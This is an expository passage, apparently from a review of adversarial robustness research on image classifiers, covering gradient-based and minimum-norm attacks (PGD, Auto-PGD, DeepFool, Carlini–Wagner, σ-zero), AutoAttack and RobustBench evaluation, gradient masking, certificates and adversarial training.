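*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives steps 3 and 4 as one formula for any norm, δ ← Π(δ + α·μ(g)), where μ(g) solves the linear problem for a ball of radius 1 and Π is the projection.

For L∞, the projection clips the change in each pixel value to the range [−ε, ε]. For L2, it multiplies any perturbation longer than ε by ε/‖δ‖₂. If ε is 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.8 shrinks to length 0.5 and keeps its direction.

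The extra steps make the attack clearly stronger. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a radius of 8/255 and steps of 2/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Seven to ten steps are still common in training, where the attack runs again for every image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained their CIFAR-10 networks with ten steps of 2/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

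### L1 steps and projections

PGD needs more care in an L1 ball because the best L1 step changes only one value, so an attack that always took that step could change at most a hundred values in a hundred steps. SLIDE, an L1 attack by Tramèr and Boneh, instead changes a fixed share of the values at each step, choosing those with the largest gradients. The default share is 1%, or about 31 values on CIFAR-10, but no fixed share suits every classifier and image.

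The projection is also more complicated. It shrinks the size of every change by the same amount λ, setting changes smaller than λ to zero, with λ set so that the resulting sizes sum to ε. With ε = 0.6, it turns (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.4, 0.2, 0).

Suppose that the first pixel value is 0.9 and can rise by only 0.1. Clipping the result gives (0.1, 0.2, 0), which uses only half the budget. The nearest point that satisfies both limits is (0.1, 0.3, 0.1), because clipping the first change brings the total down to 0.5 and the other changes don't have to shrink. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein showed that this exact projection takes about as long to compute as the ordinary one. Shirian and colleagues used the same method with an additional limit on every change, and found λ by bisection.

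Croce and Hein combined the exact projection with steps that adapt to the image. Their attack starts by changing a fifth of the values at once and later changes fewer. It searches a ball of three times the permitted radius, then one of twice that radius, and finally the permitted ball, because good perturbations on the edge of the small ball are easier to approach from inside a larger one. With 100 iterations and a radius of 12, it reduced the accuracy of 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points more than SLIDE did.

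### Step size and cycles

If the step size α is too small, the attack may run out of steps before it reaches the best part of the ball. If α is too large, the attack jumps over good perturbations. With sign steps, a pixel value can alternate between two positions on either side of the best one.

Each step of plain PGD depends only on the current δ, so if the attack returns to an earlier δ, it repeats the same sequence forever. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that this happens often when an image resists the attack. They stored a short code for every δ and stopped the attack at the first repetition.

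They tested this on 12 adversarially trained networks, with up to 1,000 iterations per image. It saved between 42% and 96% of the iterations on ten of the networks and less than 2% on the other two. Robust accuracy was identical to full PGD's on every network, since the skipped iterations could only have repeated earlier ones. Successful attacks took a median of two or three steps.

Another solution is to change the step size during the attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD, which starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last check. After halving, it returns to the best perturbation found so far. It also uses momentum,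 so each move keeps part of the previous one. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) instead drew the step size at random in *WITCHcraft*, and got better results than classical PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same amount of computation.

Studies disagree on how much Auto-PGD improves on PGD with a well-chosen fixed step. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 classifiers, using cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and found it stronger than the best of the six on 32 of them. Doldo and colleagues reported that fixed-step PGD was stronger on four of the seven networks on which they compared the two attacks, leaving robust accuracy 7 to 11 points lower. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran both attacks with cross-entropy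 on 29 leading classifiers, and the results were always within half a point of each other. Gaps as large as Doldo's are therefore more likely to come from particular networks or software settings than from a general weakness of Auto-PGD.

### The choice of loss

The loss that the attack maximizes often matters more than the step size. A network first computes a score zᵢ for each class, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). Cross-entropy is −log p_y, where y is the dataset's label. Its gradient is

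Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ − (1 − p_y)∇z_y,

where the sum runs over all classes except y. If the network is almost certain of y, then 1 − p_y and all the other probabilities are close to zero, and so is the gradient. Once the other scores trail by more than about 104, their probabilities are too small for the standard 32-bit number format and round to exactly zero. The attack then has no direction to follow.

A network can have extreme probabilities and a gradient near zero without being robust. Multiplying all its scores by 1,000 makes the probabilities extreme without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein did the reverse to a published CIFAR-10 defense. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero and PGD barely worked, but after they divided the scores by a constant, the same attack found far more errors.

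The margin loss, max zᵢ − z_y with the maximum over the wrong classes, avoids this problem by using the scores directly. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Extreme scaling can still disturb it, so Croce and Hein also proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest scores so that rescaling the scores doesn't change the result.

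The average robust accuracies across the 43 classifiers are given below. The fixed-step attack is PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, the version that was most often the strongest.

| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered average accuracy by 4 to 5.5 points, while using Auto-PGD lowered it by 1 to 2. These averages include some defenses with badly behaved gradients, and cross-entropy is not always the weaker loss. Against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 20 steps with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 45.8%, while 30 steps with a margin loss reduced it to 46.8%.

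Xie and colleagues combined the two ideas in a probability margin loss, p_max − p_y, where p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class. When p_max is well below p_y, the gradient still gives some weight to the other wrong classes. That weight falls to zero when the two probabilities are equal, so the attack then concentrates on the most probable wrong class. In otherwise identical PGD attacks on 29 classifiers, this loss always gave the lowest robust accuracy, 0.03 to 1.56 points below the best older loss. Because it uses probabilities, its gradient can still vanish when a network is extremely confident.

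The full attack first raises p_max or lowers p_y separately, then optimizes the difference. On the first CIFAR-10 classifier listed, it reduced accuracy to 71.10%, the same as AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, in about 3% of the running time.

### Targeted attacks

The attacks so far are untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack tries to produce a chosen class t, for example by maximizing log p_t or z_t − z_y. Running it once for each wrong class gives a stronger untargeted test, because the class with the second-highest score is not always the easiest to reach.

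Suppose that "horse" leads "deer" by 1 and "dog" by 2, and that the gradients of these two score differences have dual norms of 10 and 40. Dividing each lead by its dual norm, as for the linear classifier, puts the boundary with "deer" at a radius of 0.1 and the boundary with "dog" at 0.05. An attack that always targets the runner-up, here "deer", might fail in a ball of radius 0.06.

A targeted attack needs one run per target class, so researchers with many classes usually try only the highest-scoring ones. How much targeting helps depends on what the attack already does well. On their MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy under 40 steps of untargeted PGD and 92.7% under a targeted version. When Xie and colleagues added nine-target Auto-PGD to their own attack, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most another 0.52 points. The combination was stronger than AutoAttack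 on every classifier they tested and took a quarter of the time.

### How many steps and restarts are enough

Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 and steps of 0.01 on MNIST. In 40 steps, a pixel value can move by at most 0.4, but the ball is 0.6 wide. A third of the values start too far from one edge to reach it, so an unlucky start can limit the attack. More steps or more starts can compensate:

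| Steps | Starts | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a few images. The final losses were close together with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much better perturbations than PGD.

Later results suggest this conjecture is too strong, at least as a guide to measuring accuracy. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps from 1,000 starts on a subset of 1,000 images and measured 52.9%. The choice of images may explain part of this 4.3-point drop, but the drop is much larger than the 0.2 points from the extra steps. Even if most starts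 lead to similar losses, one slightly better start can push an image over the decision boundary.

A flat accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that an attack has found the worst perturbations. *MemLoss* (2025) reports 52.10% robust accuracy after both 500 and 1,000 steps, and 51.86% with ten restarts of a 40-step attack, and infers that the attack has nearly reached its full strength. This may be right for that network, but accuracy under PGD can also level off far above the true robust accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network has 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Using the margin loss in PGD often narrows the gap with little extra computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used 40 steps of PGD with that loss for most of their measurements, and put the usual difference from AutoAttack at about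 one percentage point.

Some failed attacks are easy to detect. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks that accuracy falls as the radius or the number of steps increases, and that white-box attacks, which use the network's gradients, are stronger than black-box attacks, which use only its outputs. If a black-box attack is stronger, the gradients are a poor guide for the white-box attack, a problem called gradient masking.

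In Croce and Hein's L1 tests, one CIFAR-10 defense had 41.4% accuracy under their gradient-based attack but only 20.2% under a black-box attack that tries random square-shaped changes, so the gradient-based attack had missed many perturbations that fool the network. This can also happen during adversarial training, because a network can learn to produce gradients that are useless to the attack instead of learning to classify the perturbed images.

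### Attacks without projection and attacks on a few pixels

The Frank–Wolfe method needs no projection. At each step it solves the linear problem over the whole ball, which gives a perturbation δ* on the edge, and then moves part of the way there using the update δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γδ*, with γ between 0 and 1. The line between any two points of an L1, L2 or L∞ ball stays inside the ball, so δ never leaves it. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compared the method with ordinary PGD on three types of model and two datasets. The basic version lowered accuracy more than PGD in every case. Two more elaborate versions did less well, perhaps because they changed too few values.

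Attacks with an L0 limit make large changes to a few pixels, but the gradient describes only the effect of small changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) therefore uses the gradient to suggest changes and the loss to decide whether to keep them. In 18 main tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 10,000 iterations per attack, this method was significantly stronger than an existing ensemble of sparse attacks in eight and level with it in nine. Over all the CIFAR-10 tests, with the same pixel limit for both, the method succeeded on 455 images where the ensemble failed, and failed on 263 where the ensemble succeeded.

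## Finding the smallest perturbation, and testing a model's robustness

PGD searches a ball of fixed radius. A run at 8/255 can show that a classifier errs somewhere within 8/255, but not whether 2/255 would have been enough. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer:

minimize ‖δ‖p subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

A search for the smallest perturbation returns a distance for each image. An earlier method by Szegedy and colleagues also searched for small perturbations, but it could take more than 50 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a laptop.

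### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied the distance formula for linear classifiers, margin divided by dual norm, repeatedly to deep networks:

1. For every other class, compute how far its score trails the current class's score, and the gradient of this gap.
2. Divide each gap by the L2 norm of its gradient, which estimates the distance to the boundary with that class.
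3. Move the image to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. Repeat from the new position until the classifier's answer changes.

Suppose a classifier outputs "horse" while v² − 0.25 is positive, where v is the value of a single pixel that starts at 1. The boundary is at v = 0.5. At v = 1, the function equals 0.75 and its slope is 2, so DeepFool's first step is 0.75/2 = 0.375, which lowers v to 0.625. The next two steps, 0.1125 and 0.0123, bring v to just above 0.5. The steps approach the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool enlarges the final perturbation by 2%.

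On deep networks, the method usually needed fewer than three steps. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average perturbation's L2 norm was 2.3% of the image's, and computing it took 1.1 seconds. Szegedy and colleagues' method gave 2.4%, and FGSM gave 12% at the smallest radius that fooled the network on 90% of the images. FGSM is an L∞ attack, so comparing L2 norms puts it at a slight disadvantage, but its perturbations were also three times as large in L∞.

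DeepFool does not always find the smallest perturbation. Each step moves toward the boundary nearest to the current position, which may not be the boundary nearest to the original image.

The size of the perturbations also mattered when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used them for further training. Five extra passes over images perturbed by DeepFool lowered the CIFAR-10 network's test error from 11.5% to 11.2%, while five passes over FGSM images raised it to 21.2%. On MNIST, doubling or tripling DeepFool's perturbations made the trained network less robust. The team argues that oversized perturbations can change the digit itself, for example from a 1 to a 7, which makes the original label wrong.

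### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The condition that the classifier must err is hard to handle directly. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced it with a penalty. For a target class t, their L2 attack minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(max zᵢ − z_t, 0),

where the inner maximum covers the scores of all classes except t. The penalty is positive while another class leads and zero once t has caught up, after which only the size of δ counts.

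If the weight c is too small, the objective is lower for the unchanged image than for one that changes the model's answer. With too large a c, the gradient steps mostly move the image towards the target class and do little to keep the change small. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 gradient steps each.

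A fixed weight works only if the penalty's gradient stays about the same size throughout the search. The margin works well as the penalty because scores change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example. With cross-entropy as the penalty, the gradient averaged about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the adversarial example, so a weight large enough to start the search is far too large by the end.

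To keep pixel values valid, the attack writes each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searches over w, which can be any number. The average L2 sizes of the perturbations were much smaller than DeepFool's:

| Dataset | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner, easiest target class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 |

Part of the improvement comes from extra computation. The right-hand column shows the best result from targeting each of the nine wrong classes, or each of 100 sampled classes on ImageNet, and even a single run was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks.

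The other norms needed different methods. An L∞ penalty acts only on the largest change, so shrinking that change lets another grow, and the search swings back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalize every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth whenever all changes are below it. For L0, they run the L2 attack, freeze the pixel whose change contributes least, and repeat until the attack fails.

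They also used the attacks to alter a completely black image so that the classifier labeled it as each of the ten digits in turn. An earlier L0 attack had produced recognizable drawings of 0, 2, 3 and 5, but none of the digits from the new attacks was recognizable. The classifier needed much less than the shape of a digit, although the earlier drawings could have suggested otherwise.

### σ-zero and the number of changed values

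L0 jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes at all, so it has no useful gradient. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth approximation,

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

The attack approximates the number of changed values with a sum in which a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. It minimizes this sum, divided by the number of values in the image, plus a misclassification loss. That loss is at least 1 while the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. The search therefore looks for a misclassification first, then reduces the number of changes, and looks for a misclassification again if the classifier becomes right. The attack has no weight c to tune.

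Minimizing the smooth count can still leave many tiny changes, so after each step σ-zero sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the classifier misclassifies the image and lowers it otherwise.

On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L∞ perturbations, σ-zero changed a median of 11 of an image's 3,072 values to produce an adversarial example. The best earlier attack changed 16 and took about six times as long. On a network trained on L1 perturbations, σ-zero changed a median of 32. Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with attacks that work within a fixed number of changes, and it had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 settings.

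### Robust accuracy at every radius

A list of smallest distances gives the robust accuracy at any radius:

robust accuracy at ε = share of images whose distance is greater than ε.

An image that the classifier gets wrong without an attack has distance 0. Suppose ten images have L2 distances of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. Clean accuracy is 90%, and robust accuracy is 50% at a radius of 0.5 and 20% at a radius of 1. Measuring robust accuracy with PGD would require a separate run for each radius.

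An attack may miss the smallest perturbation, so each measured distance is an upper bound on the true smallest distance, and the whole curve can only be too high. Several attacks can be combined by keeping, for each image, the smallest distance that any of them found.

### Why a failed attack does not prove robustness

One successful perturbation proves that a classifier is vulnerable at a given radius, but a failed attack may simply have missed a perturbation that exists. This happened with defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce a first network's probabilities, with all scores divided by a constant such as 100 during training. When the division is removed afterward, the scores are about 100 times larger than usual, so the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes.

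The inventors of defensive distillation had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use the scores directly, succeeded against it on every image. On CIFAR-10, the defense did raise the average L2 distance to the easiest wrong class from 0.17 to 0.36, but that is still below today's customary radius of 0.5.

Gradient masking of this kind turned out to be common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one leading conference, all of which claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, for one of three reasons:

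- Some defenses include an operation without a usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. The attack runs the real defense when it computes the network's answer, but replaces the operation with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. If the operation barely changes the image, the attack can simply treat it as if it did nothing.
- Some change the image or the network at random, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attack averages the gradients over many random draws.
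- Some run a long optimization loop on each image, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on its way back through the loop. The attack searches only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, which makes the loop irrelevant.

These attacks reduced six of the seven defenses to an accuracy of 9% or less, not counting any adversarial training that the defenders had added. The seventh, on MNIST, kept an accuracy of 55%. The two defenses that didn't mask gradients both used forms of adversarial training. One of them, Mądry and colleagues' method, kept 47% on CIFAR-10.

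Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients. Two are already familiar: black-box attacks beat white-box ones, and a larger radius does not increase the success rate. The other three are:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack with no limit on size fails on some images, although it could replace the image entirely.
- Random sampling inside the ball finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.

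The list of five signs of gradient obfuscation came with a warning that it might not cover every case, but later researchers often treated a clean result as proof. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, a defense that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes with an L∞ radius of 4/255, the noise appeared to raise an adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged 25 gradients at each step of the attack, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below the 50.9% measured without the defense. The five signs can therefore reveal a flawed test, but their absence doesn't show that a test is sound.

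### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's attempt at a test that works without expert tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy makes one untargeted run of 100 steps. It quickly disposes of most images on which the network has ordinary gradients.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss makes a run for each of nine wrong classes. It catches networks whose extreme scores make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish, and images for which the runner-up is not the easiest class to reach.
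3. FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, is a minimum-norm attack that also tries nine target classes. Like DeepFool, it moves towards linear estimates of the decision boundary, so it can succeed where climbing a loss leads nowhere.
4. Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, using up to 5,000 queries to the network. It needs no gradient, so it can expose masked gradients.

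Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, the standard version gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. Khan and colleagues report that it was more than 30 points for eight of those 13. Even so, Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum requirement for a new defense, not as the strongest possible attack.

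### RobustBench and adaptive attacks

RobustBench, Croce and colleagues' public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed radius. To keep this test meaningful, it excludes classifiers that have zero gradients almost everywhere, use randomness when they classify, or run an optimization loop on each image. Athalye and colleagues had found that much the same features misled attacks.

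A classifier can satisfy these rules and still have a weakness that AutoAttack misses. To look for it, researchers can design an adaptive attack for that particular defense after studying how it works, as Athalye and colleagues did. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench lists both a classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack and its accuracy under the best known attack, which is lower if someone has found a better attack than AutoAttack.

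Adaptive attacks take expert time, and testers may not even get a defense to run. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 papers with public code but could reproduce the defenses of only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. They then measured how often AI agents could break defenses without human help. One agent succeeded on 75% of 24 simplified versions written for teaching, but on only 13% of 51 implementations from research code. Another succeeded on 54% of the simplified versions and 21% of the research implementations. These rates are from March 2025, and newer agents could probably do much better.

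### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

AutoAttack allocates its computation in a fixed way and tests one radius at a time. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the whole curve of robust accuracy against radius with a combination of minimum-norm attacks. Their pool included σ-zero and a new version of Auto-PGD that shrinks the ball after a success and enlarges it after a failure. Each attack could restart from random points or aim at any of nine wrong classes.

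They used 30 robust classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. On 17 of the classifiers, they used an algorithm to divide a budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image among the attacks, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. At each stage, the algorithm made the addition that most reduced, per extra query, the gap between the ensemble's curve and the lowest curve the whole pool could produce. They then tested the resulting ensembles on the other 13 classifiers. For comparison, they ran AutoAttack at ten radii and connected the results.

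| Norm | Whole curve: ensemble at least as strong as AutoAttack | Customary radius only |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

These figures are for 12,000 queries. At the usual radii, the ensemble's robust accuracy was on average 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's for L2 and 0.6 lower for L1, but 0.2 higher for L∞. AutoAttack is therefore still slightly better at the L∞ test, which is what people use it for most. It also needed fewer queries at a single radius, at most about 7,000 per image on average, because it stops working on an image once an attack succeeds. The ensemble's advantage is that one run covers every radius.

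The radius affects how classifiers rank. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 classifiers moved by at least five places as the radius varied. Under L∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two places. However, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair whose L∞ curves crossed above the customary radius, so most of the L∞ reordering probably happens at smaller radii.

The choice of norm can matter even more. One CIFAR-10 classifier trained on L∞ perturbations had a robust accuracy of 66.7% at an L∞ radius of 8/255 but only 7.8% at an L1 radius of 12, so a good L∞ score is not evidence that a classifier is robust to small, high-contrast marks.

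The study shows how well the attacks in the pool work together on classifiers with usable gradients. But the pool has no gradient-free attack like Square Attack, so the ensemble could overestimate the robustness of a defense that masks gradients.

### Tested and certified robustness

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. Certificates give a lower bound. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the classifier's answer for a particular image. One kind of proof limits how much a network can amplify a change. Suppose the first part of a network turns images into lists of features, and two nearby images at distance d always have features at most 4d apart. If the rest of the network gives the same answer for any change in the features of up to 2, then no perturbation of the image up to 2/4 = 0.5 changes the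 answer. Khan and colleagues proved a general theorem of this form, but their training checks the limit on amplification only at randomly sampled points. They therefore describe their results, such as 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at a radius of 0.2, as "empirical rather than certified". When Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020, classifiers with certificates still fell well short of adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10 at large radii. Even a valid certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the radius, and that answer is wrong wherever the perturbation has changed the true label.

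## Training on worst-case perturbations

An attack on a finished classifier only measures its robustness, while adversarial training runs the attack during training so that the weights adapt to the perturbations it finds.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. In adversarial training, each image instead contributes the highest loss within its norm ball. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as

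min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε,

where E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. Suppose L is cross-entropy and the inner maximum for an image is below log 2, or about 0.69. The network then gives y a probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so no allowed perturbation changes its answer.

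Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained networks to minimize an equal mixture of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images. For a maxout network on MNIST, this reduced the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also reduced the error rate on clean images, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%.

### One training step

For CIFAR-10, a training step in the style of Mądry and colleagues works as follows:

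1. Draw a batch of images with their labels, and crop and flip the images at random.
2. Choose a random δ in the ball around each image and run PGD with the weights fixed. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255.
3. Give each perturbed image the label of its original.
4. Compute the average loss on the perturbed images and its gradient with respect to the weights, treating every δ as a constant.
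5. Move the weights a small step against this gradient and discard the perturbed images.

PGD is run again on each image in every new pass through the training data, because the weights have changed. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in using several random starts per image within a pass, since each pass uses a new one.

The choice of attack makes a large difference. They trained the same wide network on three kinds of image and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10:

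| Training images | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Perturbed by FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Perturbed by 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images classified them more accurately than clean images, but PGD fooled it every time. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, which a network can learn to recognize without becoming robust to others. Training therefore works only against perturbations like those produced by the attack used in training.

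The network also has to be large enough. Small networks that were accurate after ordinary training gave every image the same class when trained on PGD images. On MNIST, where training succeeded, Mądry and colleagues examined the weights and found part of how the network resisted attacks. The first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of these compared single pixels with a threshold. A pixel more than ε below the threshold has no effect on such a filter, whatever the attack does to it.

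### Danskin's theorem

The fourth step treats δ as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights and can shift when they change. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, justifies this shortcut under certain conditions. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss in the ball around one image. If the loss has a continuous gradient with respect to the weights, and only one perturbation δ* reaches the maximum, then

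∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

A small change in the weights affects φ by changing the loss at δ* and possibly by moving the maximum to a slightly different δ. The effect of this move is negligible, because δ* already maximizes the loss and a small shift away from it adds almost nothing to it.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example that illustrates both the theorem and a way training can fail. A network with a single weight θ has the loss max(θδ, 0)², where δ can be anything from −1 to 1. At θ = 1, the worst perturbation is δ = 1. The worst-case loss is θ² for positive θ, so its slope at θ = 1 is 2. Holding δ at 1 gives the same loss and slope, as the theorem requires.

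Now suppose the attack starts at δ = 0. The input gradient there is zero, so PGD never moves. The weight gradient is also zero, so the training step changes nothing, even though the worst-case loss is 1.

PGD usually finds a perturbation with a high loss, but not necessarily the worst one. Mądry and colleagues argued that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which the perturbation found is the worst. A training step then makes progress against perturbations in that region, with no guarantee for the rest of the ball. Their networks also contain units that have no gradient at zero, where their output has a kink, but training almost never lands exactly there. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply, but reports that the method still gives good robustness in practice, at least for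 the norm used in training.

When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at one of them may not lower the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) gave a counterexample to the claim by Mądry and colleagues that it does. The proof by Mądry and colleagues shows that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, but when there are ties, this does not imply that the opposite step lowers it.

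Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A small step of −η(1, 2) lowers the first loss by about 5η but raises the second by about 3η, so the worst-case loss rises, however small η is. A step of −η(1, 0) would lower both losses by about η.

Near-ties between perturbations seem to be common. Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, shows that attacks from different starting points end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses. Latorre and colleagues therefore compute each step from several perturbations at once. On CIFAR-10, this made robustness rise faster early in training for networks with smooth units and no batch normalization, a standard component that rescales a layer's values using their mean and spread over the batch. But ordinary PGD training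 still did better on networks with kinked units and batch normalization, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. The gap in the theory appears to have little practical effect for the usual networks.

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can also miss a perturbation that would cause an error. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 40% and two wrong classes with 30% each. Another gives the correct class 45% and a single wrong class 55%. Cross-entropy is higher for the first (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second causes an error. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses an attack that maximizes the margin loss, while still training the weights to minimize cross-entropy.

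### The exact solution for linear models

For a linear classifier, a formula replaces the attack. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let h be a loss that falls as the margin y(w·x + b) grows, such as the logistic loss h(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)). The perturbation with the highest loss is then the one with the smallest margin:

max_δ h(y(w·(x + δ) + b)) = h(y(w·x + b) + min_δ y(w·δ)).

The minimum on the right is −ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w (L1 for an L∞ ball, L2 for L2 and L∞ for L1). The training objective therefore becomes the average of

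h(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖\*).

For the earlier classifier with weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and a margin of 0.06, a worst-case perturbation of radius 0.05 reduces the margin to 0.01 under L∞, 0.029 under L2 and 0.035 under L1. The formula ignores the limits on pixel values, and these limits can only weaken the attack.

Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* that the objective is convex if h is convex. Training then cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, and specialized solvers can find the best weights accurately.

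In the L∞ case, the radius ε determines which pixels matter. Suppose a pixel's value is always μ above some midpoint in one class and μ below it in the other. Giving the pixel a weight of size |w| adds μ|w| to the clean margin, but an attack can reduce the margin by ε|w|, so the best weight is zero once ε exceeds μ.

### Comparison with a penalty on the weights

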